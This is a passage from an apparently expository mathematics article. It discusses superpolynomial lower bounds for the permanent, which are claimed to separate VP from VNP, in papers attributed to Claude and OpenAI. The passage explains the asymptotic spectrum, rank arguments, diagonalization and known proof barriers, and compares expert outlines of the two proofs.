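In every characteristic other than 2, a bound of this kind for the permanent already implies one for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. Because the latter is VNP-complete, substituting variables and constants into a Hamiltonian cycle polynomial for N points gives the n×n permanent, where N is at most $n^a$ for some fixed a. A circuit for the larger polynomial therefore has at least as many gates as the permanent requires, and since log n is at least (log N)/a, this number is more than

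$$2^{\,c(\log n)^{4/3}}\ \ge\ 2^{\,c\,a^{-4/3}(\log N)^{4/3}}.$$

The reduction changes only the constant. If N is $n^3$, for example, the constant falls to about 23% of its old value. The exponent 4/3 stays the same, as does OpenAI's 5/4 in the corresponding calculation, so every VNP-complete family gets a bound of the same form as the permanent's. An exponential bound would lose more in such a reduction. With N = $n^3$, a bound of $2^n$ for the permanent would become only $2^{N^{1/3}}$ for the other polynomial.

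This argument doesn't work in characteristic 2, where the permanent equals the determinant, so the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial needs a separate proof there, which Claude's paper gives. Aaronson and 凤凰网 describe OpenAI's result only for the permanent. That result proves VP ≠ VNP over every field of characteristic other than 2, while Claude's two bounds, as Faisal reports them, together prove it over every field.

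### Border circuits

Both papers also bound the size of border circuits, which only have to approximate the permanent, and these are the stronger theorems. (OpenAI's machine-checked version covers only exact circuits.)

The border bounds could in principle have been much harder to prove than the exact ones, because approximation sometimes helps. *Burnside Problems for Matrix Semigroup Quotients with Applications to Border Complexity* (2026) constructs explicit polynomials with integer coefficients that algebraic branching programs of a given width can approximate but not compute exactly. These programs compute a polynomial by multiplying matrices of linear polynomials, and the width is the size of the matrices.

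The paper defines approximation using the Zariski closure instead of ε. It treats each polynomial as the list of its coefficients, so the polynomials with programs of a given size form a set of points in a high-dimensional space. The Zariski closure of this set consists of all points that satisfy every polynomial equation that holds on the whole set. Over an algebraically closed field, such as the complex numbers, the same construction for circuits gives the polynomials that border circuits can compute.

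If the permanent has no border circuit of size s, then some polynomial equation in the coefficients holds for every polynomial that circuits of size s compute but fails for the permanent. Researchers in Geometric Complexity Theory set out to find test polynomials of this kind for the determinant. The new theorems imply that such tests exist for all circuit sizes below the bounds, but knowing that a test exists is not enough to write it down.

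### The bounds in numbers

Because the constants are unknown, we can't say how many gates the theorems require for a particular matrix. Setting both constants to 1 and using logarithms to base 2 shows how fast the bounds grow. For n = $2^{27}$, log n is 27. The cube root of 27 is 3, so Claude's bound is $n^3$. The fourth root is about 2.28, so OpenAI's is about $n^{2.3}$. The table gives both bounds as powers of n for several matrix sizes. It does the same for $2^n$, which equals $n^{n/\log n}$ and is roughly the size of the best known circuits.

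| n | Claude's bound | OpenAI's bound | $2^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^8$ = 256 | $n^2$ | $n^{1.7}$ | $n^{32}$ |
| $2^{16}$ = 65,536 | $n^{2.5}$ | $n^2$ | $n^{4096}$ |
| $2^{27}$ ≈ 134 million | $n^3$ | $n^{2.3}$ | about $n^{5{,}000{,}000}$ |
| $2^{81}$ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ | $n^{4.3}$ | $n^3$ | exponent about 3 × 10²² |
| $2^{1000}$, a 302-digit number | $n^{10}$ | $n^{5.6}$ | exponent about 10²⁹⁸ |

For small matrices, the new bounds are weaker than the trivial bound of $n^2-1$ gates. For a 30×30 matrix, the trivial bound is 899 gates, while Claude's bound is about 320 and OpenAI's is about 160 with the constant set to 1. Claude's bound exceeds $n^2$ only above n = 256, and OpenAI's only above n = 65,536.

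The true constants could easily be smaller than 1, and the bounds are very sensitive to them. If c were 1/10, Claude's bound would exceed $n^3$ only for n above $2^{27{,}000}$, and OpenAI's only for n above $2^{810{,}000}$. No computer could store a matrix of either size. As stated, the theorems are therefore consistent with circuits of size $n^3$ for every matrix that anyone will ever use.

This is normal for asymptotic results, and it follows from the definition of VP. The polynomial that bounds the circuit size can have an enormous constant term, so for any finite list of matrix sizes, one can choose a constant term larger than all the circuit sizes they require. Even an exact table of the permanent's circuit size for every n up to a billion wouldn't settle whether the permanent is in VP, because membership depends only on how the circuit size grows as n goes to infinity.

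The new bounds differ most from the earlier record in how fast they grow. OpenAI's August lower bound, of order $n^2\log\log n$, is only about $10n^2$ at $n = 2^{1000}$, ignoring its constant, compared with $n^{10}$ for Claude's November bound. The exponent in the August bound stays at 2 however large $n$ becomes.

Claude's bound is also asymptotically larger than OpenAI's November bound, whatever the two constants are. But if OpenAI's constant is r times Claude's, with r > 1, Claude's bound is the larger one only when log n is above $r^{12}$, because the exponents 4/3 and 5/4 differ by 1/12. For r = 2, this means n must be above $2^{4096}$.

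Both lower bounds are far below the size of the best known circuits, which is about $2^n$. At n = $2^{27}$, with the constant set to 1, Claude's bound is $2^{81}$, a 25-digit number, while $2^n$ has about 40 million digits. In general, the logarithm of the lower bound is a power of log n, while the logarithm of the upper bound is about n. Nobody knows how to build circuits for the permanent of size $n^{\log n}=2^{(\log n)^2}$, which is quasi-polynomial, or of the smaller size $n^{\sqrt{\log n}}$, but neither theorem rules them out. At n = $2^{1000}$, these sizes are $n^{1000}$ and about $n^{32}$.

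## How Claude's proof works

Fortnow outlined Claude's proof the day after its release. The proof uses a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum to split the problem into two cases, then settles one with a rank argument and the other with a diagonalization. It uses essentially no algebraic geometry. Aaronson, who stressed that he understood little so far, saw in both companies' papers a "highly nontrivial" compression or shortening, followed by a diagonalization.

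These two blog posts only outline a 70-page paper and leave out most of the steps. But the three tools are much older than the proof, and the literature on them explains what each does and why none of them had been enough to prove Valiant's conjecture.

### The asymptotic spectrum

Strassen developed this theory between 1986 and 1991 for matrix multiplication, but it applies to many kinds of objects that one can add, multiply and compare. The comparison a ≤ b means one can obtain a from b by an allowed kind of conversion. The theory compares large powers of objects, because many copies of an object converted together can yield more than the same copies converted separately.

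As a small example, suppose a noisy channel transmits the letters 0 to 4, arranged in a circle, and the receiver may mix up neighbouring letters but no others. One letter can carry at most two messages that the receiver will always tell apart, such as 0 and 2. Two letters can therefore carry at least 2·2 = 4 such messages. They can also carry five, using the words 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43, because any two of these words have letters two steps apart in at least one position. This amounts to √5 ≈ 2.24 messages per letter.

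*Asymptotic completions of preordered semirings* (2026) describes how Zuiddam put such problems into Strassen's framework. The objects are graphs, with a point for each letter and a line between any two letters that the receiver may mix up. Adding two graphs means placing them side by side, and multiplying them means forming all words with one letter from each. The number N is the graph with N points and no lines. G ≤ H if one can replace the letters of G by letters of H so that distinguishable letters stay distinguishable. So $N\le G^k$ means that k letters are enough for N safe messages.

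A spectral point is a function F that gives every object a nonnegative number and respects all of this structure. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) lists the conditions:

$$F(1)=1,\qquad F(a+b)=F(a)+F(b),\qquad F(ab)=F(a)F(b),\qquad a\le b\ \Rightarrow\ F(a)\le F(b).$$

The first two conditions imply that F(N) = N for every whole number N. In 1979 Lovász introduced a function θ on graphs that satisfies all four conditions, and its value for the five letters in a circle is √5. If words of k letters allow N safe messages, then $N\le(\sqrt5)^k$, so each letter contributes a factor of at most √5 on average, however long the words are.

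One spectral point gives one such bound. The asymptotic spectrum is the set of all spectral points, and Strassen's duality theorem shows that together they account for every obstacle to converting large powers. The theorem allows a little waste. It considers conversions of the form

$$a^n\ \le\ 2^{o(n)}\,b^n,$$

where o(n) grows more slowly than n, so the waste per copy becomes negligible. Such conversions exist exactly when F(a) ≤ F(b) for every spectral point F.

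One direction follows easily by applying F to both sides, taking nth roots and letting n grow. For the other direction, suppose no such conversion exists. Then one can add b ≤ a as a new rule without creating a contradiction such as 2 ≤ 1, and keep adding rules until any two objects are comparable. In such an order, every object x has a definite place among the fractions. For example, if three copies of x are at most 7, then x is at most 7/3. Taking F(x) to be the number at that place gives a spectral point with F(a) ≥ F(b), and a slightly more careful argument gives F(a) > F(b).

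This argument requires every nonzero object to lie between 1 and some whole number, but otherwise hardly depends on what the objects are. Wigderson and Zuiddam (2025) survey the many areas where the theory now applies.

Strassen's own objects were tensors, which are arrays of numbers with several indices. A tensor with three indices is the same thing as a polynomial whose terms each have one variable from each of three groups, such as

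$$W=u'vw+uv'w+uvw'.$$

W is the earlier example for border circuits, which takes three products to compute exactly but only two to approximate. Suppose we multiply k copies of W, each with its own variables, and treat any product of k variables from the same group as a single variable. Multiplying out the exact expression gives $3^k$ products. The approximation gives only $2^k$ for each value of ε, and combining the results for 2k + 1 values of ε gives the exact answer. For 20 copies, this takes about 43 million products instead of 3.5 billion.

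A spectral point shows that the cost per copy can't fall below 2. Arrange the coefficients of W in a table, with rows for u and u′ and columns for the products of the other variables:

| | vw | v′w | vw′ | v′w′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| u′ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two rows are independent, so the table has rank 2. Ranks of this kind, called flattening ranks, are spectral points, so k copies of W need at least $2^k$ products. Other spectral points take other values. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026) proves that the values of the spectral points on any complex tensor fill a single closed interval. For W, the interval runs from about 1.89 to 2. The upper end is the number of products one needs per copy, and the lower end is the number of independent products one can extract per copy.

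Fortnow writes that Claude's paper uses a variant of this theory, which can be varied in several ways. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* changes the allowed conversions. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes about $n^\omega$ operations for some exponent ω, and a recent proof shows that ω ≤ 9/4. That paper identifies the properties of spectral points that such a proof uses and considers all functions with these properties. The largest value that any of them gives to 2×2 matrix multiplication is exactly $2^{9/4}$, so proving a smaller bound on ω requires some further property. Other variants change which values F can take. According to *Asymptotic completions of preordered semirings*, some extensions of the duality theorem need functions into other number-like systems as well as the nonnegative real numbers.

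### The rank method

Suppose someone writes the polynomial $f=x_1y_1+\dots+x_ny_n$ as a sum of r products,

$$f=g_1(x)h_1(y)+\dots+g_r(x)h_r(y),$$

where each g contains only x-variables and each h only y-variables. Obviously r = n is possible. To see that no smaller r will do, write the coefficients of a polynomial in a table with a row for every product of x-variables and a column for every product of y-variables. For example, the table for $(a_1x_1+a_2x_2)(b_1y_1+b_2y_2)$ is

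$$\begin{pmatrix}a_1b_1&a_1b_2\\a_2b_1&a_2b_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows are multiples of $(b_1,b_2)$, so the rank is at most 1. The table for any product g(x)h(y) also has rank at most 1, whatever the degrees. Adding polynomials adds their tables, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so the table for f has rank at most r. But the rows $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and columns $y_1,\dots,y_n$ of this table form the identity matrix, which has rank n, so r ≥ n.

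This proof works over every field. It also covers approximation, because a table has rank at most r exactly when all its (r+1)×(r+1) subdeterminants are zero, and if they are zero for every ε ≠ 0, they are still zero in the limit. Both properties are useful because Claude's theorem covers all fields and border circuits, though the diagonalization has to cover them too.

But a high rank doesn't mean that a polynomial is hard for general circuits. Take

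$$(x_1+y_1)(x_2+y_2)\cdots(x_n+y_n).$$

In the expansion of $(x_1 + y_1)\cdots(x_n + y_n)$, each of the $2^n$ products of x-variables appears with exactly one product of y-variables, the one with the remaining indices. The table of coefficients, with a row for each product of x-variables and a column for each product of y-variables, is therefore a permutation matrix of rank $2^n$, so writing the polynomial as a sum of products of the form g(x)h(y) takes $2^n$ products. A circuit needs only 2n − 1 gates to compute it, because it can multiply factors that contain both kinds of variables.

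The permanent also has a large rank. We can split the 4×4 matrix into its first two rows and its last two. If a product takes one entry from each of the first two rows, in two different columns, only entries from the other two columns can complete it to a term of the permanent.

There are six pairs of columns, so the table has rank 6. For an n×n matrix split after row k, the rank is the binomial coefficient $\binom nk$. The determinant has the same ranks, since its signs only multiply rows and columns of the table by −1 within each block. In 1991 Nisan used these tables to prove exponential lower bounds for formulas in which xy and yx are different. His bounds apply to the determinant as well as the permanent, so this measure alone can't separate the two polynomials.

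A rank argument also requires showing that the circuits in question have low rank. Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas proved this for shallow circuits by first converting them to a special form. Such conversions can depend on the field, even though the rank bound does not. Forbes extended their theorem to every field in two ways, one of which uses general results from logic to transfer the argument.

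### Diagonalization

Diagonalization is a way to build an object that differs from every member of a class, by making it differ from each one in turn. Cantor used it in 1891 to show that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any such list, he constructed a sequence whose nth digit differs from the nth digit of the nth sequence on the list, so the new sequence can't be on the list.

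Over a finite field, a similar method can defeat many circuits at each step. For example, in a circuit with 20 gates and ten variables over the field with three elements, each gate applies one of two operations to two inputs. Each input is one of at most 32 things: three constants, ten variables and 19 other gates. There are therefore at most 2·32² = $2^{11}$ options per gate, and at most $2^{220}$ such circuits.

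We now choose the coefficients of a new polynomial one by one. The first can be 0, 1 or 2. We pick the value that occurs least often as the first coefficient among the circuits' polynomials, so at most a third of the circuits match it. We choose the second coefficient in the same way, counting only the circuits that matched the first. After 139 coefficients no circuit is left, because $3^{139}$ is larger than $2^{220}$. There are 184,756 possible terms of degree at most 10, far more than the 139 needed.

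For circuits of size $n^k$ with a fixed k, this procedure needs only polynomially many terms. The new polynomial is then in VP, since a circuit can compute its terms separately and add them up. So for every k there is a family in VP that needs more than $n^k$ gates. But each k gives a different family, and VP ≠ VNP requires a single family in VNP that needs more than $n^k$ gates for every k.

#### Arbitrary constants

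Over the complex numbers, one can't list even the circuits with a single gate, because cx is a different polynomial for every constant c. The usual remedy is to separate a circuit's shape from its constants. There are only finitely many shapes with s gates, and each has at most 2s constants, since every gate has two inputs. For a given shape, the coefficients of the output are fixed polynomials in these constants, so at most 2s of the coefficients can be algebraically independent. Therefore no circuit with s gates can compute a polynomial with 2s + 1 algebraically independent coefficients.

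Some infinite fields, such as the field of algebraic numbers, contain no algebraically independent elements, so over them one can use equations instead. For instance, the shape $(ax+b)^2$ produces only squares, so the coefficients of its output $Ax^2+Bx+C$ satisfy the earlier test for squares, $B^2-4AC=0$. The polynomial $x^2+1$ fails this test, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ produces it. (In characteristic 2 it passes, because $4=0$, and there $x^2+1=(x+1)^2$.) Such an equation always exists when a shape has fewer constants than its output has coefficients. Limits of the shape's outputs also satisfy the equation, so the same argument works for approximations.

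Raz developed this idea into a method based on what he called elusive functions. The curve $(t,t^2,\dots,t^m)$ is a simple example, because no affine map from m − 1 dimensions to m dimensions has an image that contains the whole curve. Raz asked for an explicit curve that is also not contained in the image of any map of degree 2, and showed that one would give a superpolynomial lower bound for the permanent. For general circuits, this remained a plan. *Arithmetic circuit lower bounds from sumset expansion* (2026) used his framework to prove new lower bounds, but they exceed the number of variables by more than a constant factor only for circuits of depth below about log n/log log n.

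#### Staying inside VNP

The other problem is that the new polynomial has to lie in VNP. Hard polynomials as such are easy to find, and the counting above shows that almost all polynomials are hard. To get one in VNP, it is enough to have a quick rule for its coefficients. Suppose a Boolean circuit of polynomial size decides, for every $e\in\{0,1\}^n$, whether the product of the variables with $e_i=1$ has coefficient 1 or 0. If c(e) is the answer, the polynomial is

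$$f(x)=\sum_{e\in\{0,1\}^n}c(e)\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-e_i+e_ix_i).$$

Each factor is $x_i$ when $e_i=1$ and 1 when $e_i=0$. To make this a proper VNP sum, we replace the Boolean circuit for c with a polynomial that has extra 0/1 variables for the values of the circuit's gates. For the permanent, e must have exactly one 1 in every row and column of the matrix.

The diagonal polynomial doesn't come with such a rule. Each of its coefficients depends on a vote among an enormous number of circuits, and each vote depends on the results of the earlier ones. If the target is $n^k$ gates for a fixed k, there are few enough results to build into the circuit as constants, but a superpolynomial target produces too many.

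Santhanam and Tzameret had already connected diagonalization with VP and VNP in *A Diagonalization-Based Approach to Lower Bounds in Proof Complexity*. They constructed an explicit sequence of logical formulas such that VP ≠ VNP if and only if the formulas have no polynomial-size proofs in the ideal proof system (IPS), where a proof is an algebraic circuit. They left open whether such proofs exist.

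### How the two cases fit together

Kannan's 1982 proof is a classic precedent for a proof with two cases, one of them a diagonalization. He wanted to find, for every fixed k, a problem that has no Boolean circuits of size $n^k$ but is still fairly easy to describe. He looked in the class $\Sigma_2$, which contains questions of the form "is there an x such that a quickly checkable condition holds for all y?" Diagonalization gave him a hard problem, but its description was more complicated than this form allows.

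Kannan then considered two cases. If some NP problem has no polynomial-size circuits, that problem is a hard example, because NP is part of $\Sigma_2$. If all NP problems have polynomial-size circuits, a theorem of Karp and Lipton turns the more complicated descriptions into $\Sigma_2$ descriptions, so the diagonal problem is in $\Sigma_2$. The proof does not require knowing which case is true.

In an algebraic version of this, the assumption VP = VNP gives small circuits for each family in VNP, but the diagonalization may have to handle many different polynomials of the same size. In *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), these polynomials encode whether logical formulas have solutions. Each formula has its own polynomial, and all of them need circuits within a common size bound. The paper therefore constructs a universal family in VNP over every finite field. If VP = VNP, this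 family has small circuits, and they provide small circuits for all the others.

It is unclear how closely Claude's proof resembles either of these arguments, since Fortnow and Aaronson describe only some of its parts.

A proof by contradiction would start by assuming that the theorem is false, which means that for every constant c > 0, there are infinitely many m for which the m×m permanent has a circuit no larger than Claude's bound. This is weaker than assuming small circuits for all m. A circuit for one matrix size also works for smaller matrices, which can be padded with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, but it doesn't help with larger ones. Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson mentions whether the paper starts from this assumption.

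According to Fortnow, the two cases in Claude's proof come from the variant of the asymptotic spectrum. He doesn't specify which objects it compares, which conversions it allows or what condition separates the cases. In Strassen's original theorem, either large powers of b convert almost without loss into large powers of a, or some spectral point F has F(a) > F(b). These are natural alternatives to split on, but Fortnow doesn't identify them with Claude's two cases. The original theorem also doesn't give a rate at which the loss per copy disappears. Claude's bound is explicit, so its proof must control any such losses somewhere.

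The rank case needs more than a proof of high rank, because a polynomial with high rank can still have tiny circuits, as the product of the factors $x_i+y_i$ shows. The proof must also use some additional information about the circuits or the polynomial. Fortnow doesn't identify the matrix or say where this information comes from.

**The diagonal case.** This part has to handle arbitrary constants and produce a polynomial in VNP. The polynomial doesn't have to be the permanent, because Valiant's reductions carry a lower bound for any family in VNP over to the VNP-complete polynomials. Neither post describes the diagonal polynomial or explains why it lies in VNP.

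Aaronson places a compression step before the diagonalization but doesn't explain what the proof compresses. Some kind of compression would help because circuits with fewer than N constants can't compute a polynomial with N independent coefficients. Describing the same circuits with fewer constants would therefore reduce the number of coefficients needed. Fortnow doesn't mention compression, so it's unclear whether the step belongs to the split or only to the diagonal case.

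Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson derives the 4/3 in the bound $2^{\Omega((\log m)^{4/3})}$. As calculated above, Claude's theorem guarantees that more than $m^k$ gates are needed only once $\log m$ is of order $k^3$. If order $k^2$ were enough, the exponent would be 3/2. An explanation of the 4/3 would therefore have to show why the proof needs $\log m$ to be of order $k^3$.

Exponents like this often come from a trade-off. In the reduction to depth four, for example, raising the degree of the factors means each takes more terms to write out, but the outer sum needs fewer products, and degree √d balances the two. A proof with two cases can have a similar trade-off, because its final bound can only be as good as the bound from the weaker case.

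## How OpenAI's proof works and how it differs

OpenAI's preprint, *VP and VNP are different*, is less than half as long as Claude's paper, but experts have explained even less of it. Fortnow's outline covers only Claude's proof. Aaronson mentions only the compression and the final diagonalization, which he sees in both papers. He doesn't say what OpenAI's proof compresses, state any of its lemmas or explain the exponent 5/4.

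Experts haven't published enough detail to set out the argument lemma by lemma. But an older proof shows how shortening and diagonalization can work together, and the two bounds put some limits on how the proofs can differ.

### A precedent

SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. In 1999 Lipton and Viglas, building on earlier work by Fortnow, proved that no algorithm that uses very little memory solves SAT in $n^{1.41}$ steps.

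Suppose some algorithm with little memory solves SAT in $n^c$ steps. Call a problem checkable in t steps if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in t steps. Ignoring small factors, the argument goes as follows:

1. Take any problem checkable in $n^2$ steps. One can translate it into a formula of length about $n^2$, so the SAT algorithm solves it in about $n^{2c}$ steps.
2. Shorten this computation. Cut it into $n^c$ blocks of $n^c$ steps each, and write down the contents of the memory at the end of every block. These snapshots are short because the memory is small. The computation is correct if every block leads from one snapshot to the next, and checking any single block takes only $n^c$ steps.
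3. Whether some block is wrong is itself a checkable question, with an input of length about $n^c$. The SAT algorithm answers it in about $(n^c)^c=n^{c^2}$ steps. The snapshots therefore serve as a proof that a computer can check in about $n^{c^2}$ steps.
4. If $c^2<2$, every problem checkable in $n^2$ steps is now checkable in noticeably fewer. But diagonalization produces a problem for which this is impossible.

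So c must be at least √2 ≈ 1.414, because step 2 halves the exponent and each use of the SAT algorithm multiplies it by c. Williams later raised the bound to about $n^{1.80}$ by combining steps of this kind in a better order. Buss and Williams then proved that no other order gives a higher bound.

An algebraic circuit may need all its intermediate results at once, so there may be no short snapshots of its computation. We would therefore need another way to shorten the computation, such as reducing the number of gates. If VP = VNP let us rewrite every circuit with $n^3$ gates as one with $n^2$ gates, this would contradict the diagonalization in the previous section, which produces polynomials that need more than $n^2$ gates but fewer than $n^3$.

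Another possibility is to keep the gates and reduce the number of constants, which would also help the diagonalization. For example, $(ax+b)(cx+d)$ has four constants, but if $a$ and $c$ are nonzero, it equals $e(x+f)(x+g)$, which has only three, with $e = ac$, $f = b/a$ and $g = d/c$. Aaronson's "compression" or "shortening" could refer to either of these possibilities or to something else.

### Where 5/4 could come from

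Claude's exponent, 4/3, equals 1 + 1/3, and OpenAI's, 5/4, equals 1 + 1/4. Claude's theorem rules out circuits of size $n^k$ once log n is of order $k^3$, and OpenAI's once log n is of order $k^4$.

A proof that repeatedly passes to a smaller matrix would produce exactly this pattern. Suppose the n×n permanent has circuits of size $n^k$ for every n. Then the permanent of a matrix of side $n^{1/k}$ has a circuit with only n gates, which may be small enough to use as one piece of a larger construction. But replacing n by $n^{1/k}$ divides log n by k. With k = 10 and n = $2^{10{,}000}$, four such replacements give matrices of side

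$$2^{10{,}000}\to 2^{1000}\to 2^{100}\to 2^{10}\to 2,$$

and then there is nothing left to work with. A proof with j replacements needs log n to be at least about $k^j$, so it can rule out exponents k up to about $(\log n)^{1/j}$. The resulting lower bound is

$$n^{\Omega((\log n)^{1/j})}=2^{\Omega((\log n)^{1+1/j})}.$$

Four replacements give OpenAI's bound and three give Claude's. A single one would give $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$.

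This is only arithmetic, and neither Aaronson nor Fortnow describes such replacements. A proof could also incur the whole loss in one step, for instance by using a construction that works only when n is at least $2^{k^4}$. Either way, Claude's proof has to save a factor of k somewhere, but the bounds alone don't show whether it does so through a different idea or a more careful version of the same one.

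The precedent also suggests a simpler explanation that doesn't work. An argument that uses the assumed circuits twice often ends up applying the size bound to itself. If $s(n)=2^{(\log n)^a}$, then

$$s(s(n))=2^{(\log n)^{a^2}}.$$

A contradiction that appears whenever $s(s(n))$ is below $n^{\log n}$ would therefore give bounds with $a$ up to √2, as in the proof about SAT. To get 5/4 this way, the contradiction would have to appear at $a^2=25/16$, and to get 4/3, at $a^2=16/9$. Neither value is a natural threshold for a proof, so I'd weakly guess that the losses add up in some other way.

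### Similar proofs or different routes?

Sources differ on how similar the two proofs are. Aaronson says the techniques "look similar". 凤凰网 writes that the two companies took different routes, with different methods, lengths and bounds. 张 (2026), in the Chinese newspaper report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, writes that the proofs share some ideas but differ at some key steps, without specifying which.

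The claim that the two proofs take different routes has the least support. 凤凰网 gives no mathematical details of either method, and the other two differences are weak evidence that the ideas differ. Two proofs with the same structure can give different bounds if one uses tighter estimates. Claude's paper also proves more, including a result on the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial in characteristic 2. Page counts are a poor guide to the length of the argument here, since OpenAI's shorter paper comes with about six times as much Lean code.

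Aaronson is an expert and refers to actual steps, so his description deserves more weight. But he gave it the day after the papers came out. In his next post, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that he and his dinner guests were still trying to process both proofs that evening. His outline is also very coarse, as a comparison with Fortnow's account of Claude's proof makes clear:

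| Ingredient | Claude's proof, according to Fortnow | Claude's proof, according to Aaronson | OpenAI's proof, according to Aaronson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of the asymptotic spectrum | Splits the proof into two cases | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Rank argument | Settles one case | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Compression or shortening | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Diagonalization | Settles the other case | Final step | Final step |
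| Geometric Complexity Theory | Essentially no algebraic geometry | Not used | Not used |

The two accounts of Claude's proof share only the diagonalization and the absence of geometric methods. Aaronson doesn't mention the split into cases or the rank argument, even though Claude's proof has both, so we can't conclude that OpenAI's proof lacks them just because he doesn't mention them. It might have the same two cases, split the problem differently, or handle everything with one compression and one diagonalization. The last option would fit a 30-page paper, but for the reasons above, the length is weak evidence.

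Even the shared ingredients could differ considerably. Two proofs could diagonalize against different classes and keep the new polynomial inside VNP in unrelated ways. 张's description fits the available evidence best, since the proofs seem to share an overall plan, but their different exponents show that at least one quantitative step differs.

### The OpenAI manuscript in Claude's bibliography

One possible reason for the similarities is that both models could draw on the same literature, including OpenAI's recent work. Claude's paper cites more than 100 works. According to 凤凰网, one of the newest is a manuscript by OpenAI, whose title the article doesn't give.

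It is presumably not OpenAI's proof of VP ≠ VNP, which came out almost four hours after Claude's paper. That still leaves many candidates. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Fortnow's website, lists 73 OpenAI papers on theoretical computer science alone as of 7 October. Three of its topics are close to the subject of Claude's paper:

- **The cubic lower bound for the permanent's determinantal complexity.** This was the record for a closely related problem, so a paper on VP ≠ VNP would have good reason to cite it as background. It's unlikely to be part of the proof, given the cubic limit on arguments of this kind.
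- **Lower bounds for iterated matrix multiplication.** These concern homogeneous circuits of depth five and a polynomial in VP, so they can't separate VP from VNP by themselves.
- **The proof that matrices can be multiplied in about $n^{9/4}$ operations.** This one has the clearest connection to Claude's methods. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* extends a theorem of Strassen's about the spectrum from matrix multiplication to polynomial multiplication, which is central to the 9/4 proof. Claude's proof uses a variant of the same theory.

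OpenAI's August collection, which includes an $n^2\log\log n$ bound for the permanent's circuit size, is another obvious candidate. Aaronson did not see OpenAI's proof that 9/4 is also a lower bound for matrix multiplication until the evening of 24 November, so that proof is not one.

If the cited manuscript is the one on matrix multiplication, Claude's proof might use a result that an OpenAI model found. But the citation alone doesn't establish this, since the bibliography also includes Mulmuley, whose geometric programme the proof doesn't use.

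The oldest entry is more suggestive. It is a 1918 work by Hardy and Ramanujan, whose best-known paper from that year estimates the number p(n) of partitions of n, the ways to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers when order doesn't matter. There are five partitions of 4, for example: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. Their formula is

$$p(n)\sim\frac{1}{4n\sqrt3}\,e^{\pi\sqrt{2n/3}}.$$

Partitions come up naturally in the study of large powers of a tensor. Permuting the n copies splits the power into parts, with at most one type for each partition of n. If a measure such as rank adds up over these parts, keeping only the largest part loses at most a factor of p(n), the number of partitions of n. For n = 100 this factor is about 190 million, or 1.21 per copy. For n = 10,000 it has 107 digits but is only about 1.025 per copy.

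Counting partitions would be one way to get the explicit rate that Strassen's theorem doesn't give. I can't rule out that the paper counts them for another purpose or cites a different work from 1918.

### Could the methods give larger bounds?

Neither Aaronson nor Fortnow discusses improvements. If the two proofs are as similar as Aaronson thinks, the step that saves a factor of k in Claude's proof might also work in OpenAI's and give a shorter proof of the larger bound.

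OpenAI's result might also extend to characteristic 2. If its diagonalization constructs a hard polynomial in VNP without dividing by 2, Valiant's reductions would extend the bound to the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial in characteristic 2. But if the proof relies on properties that the permanent has only in other characteristics, the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial would need a new argument.

Getting much closer to the upper bound of about $2^n$ is harder. Boolean arguments like Kannan's, which assume small circuits and then diagonalize, have a well-known limit. They apply the assumed circuits to inputs as large as such a circuit, so the size s(n) becomes s(s(n)), and the argument fails when this reaches $2^n$. A function s with s(s(n)) of about $2^n$ is called half-exponential. It grows faster than any quasi-polynomial function but more slowly than $2^{n^{\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed ε > 0.

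If the November proofs have this limit too, their bounds are far below it. Applying OpenAI's bound to itself raises the exponent from 5/4 to 25/16, and even a bound of $2^{(\log n)^{100}}$ would only become $2^{(\log n)^{10{,}000}}$, still far below $2^n$ for large n. The limit by itself would therefore allow a bound of $n^{\log n}$ and every larger quasi-polynomial bound, but it would prevent the same kind of argument from proving that the permanent needs circuits of size $2^{n^{\varepsilon}}$.

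## How the proofs avoid the known barriers

A barrier is a theorem showing that a family of proof techniques can't settle a question. Researchers prove barriers to show that a problem needs new techniques, as Gasarch (2026) explains in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. The best-known barriers concern Boolean circuits and ordinary computers, but several have versions for polynomials.

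Aaronson writes that diagonalization should let the November proofs evade the natural proofs barrier. He expects there is also an explanation of how they evade an algebraic version of relativization, but he can't yet give one.

### Natural proofs

The parity function outputs whether the number of 1s among n input bits is odd. One classic proof shows that small AND-OR-NOT circuits of constant depth can't compute parity. For any such circuit, most of the inputs can be fixed so that the output no longer depends on the rest. Parity always depends on the remaining inputs, but so does almost every random function. The proof therefore also shows that these circuits can't compute almost all other functions.

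Razborov and Rudich noticed in the 1990s that most circuit lower bounds have this feature. Forbes, Shpilka and Volk (2017), in *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds*, restate their three conditions. A Boolean function of n bits is a table of $N=2^n$ values, and a natural proof rests on a property of such tables with

- usefulness: every function with a polynomial-size circuit has the property;
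- largeness: a random function lacks it with probability at least 1/poly(N);
- constructivity: a computer can check it from the table in time polynomial in N.

In the parity proof, usefulness holds only for constant-depth circuits. One can check the property by trying every way of fixing each input to 0 or 1 or leaving it free, which makes $3^n$ cases, or about $N^{1.58}$.

The barrier comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom function has a secret key of λ bits and, for each key, a small circuit. When the key is random, no feasible test can tell the function from a random one. Cryptographers believe that some of these functions resist every test that takes less than exponential time in a fixed power of λ. If λ is a large enough power of n, they resist even tests that take time polynomial in $2^n$. A natural property would give such a test, because every keyed function has the property, random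 functions often lack it, and it can be checked within that time. So if these pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can give a superpolynomial lower bound for general Boolean circuits.

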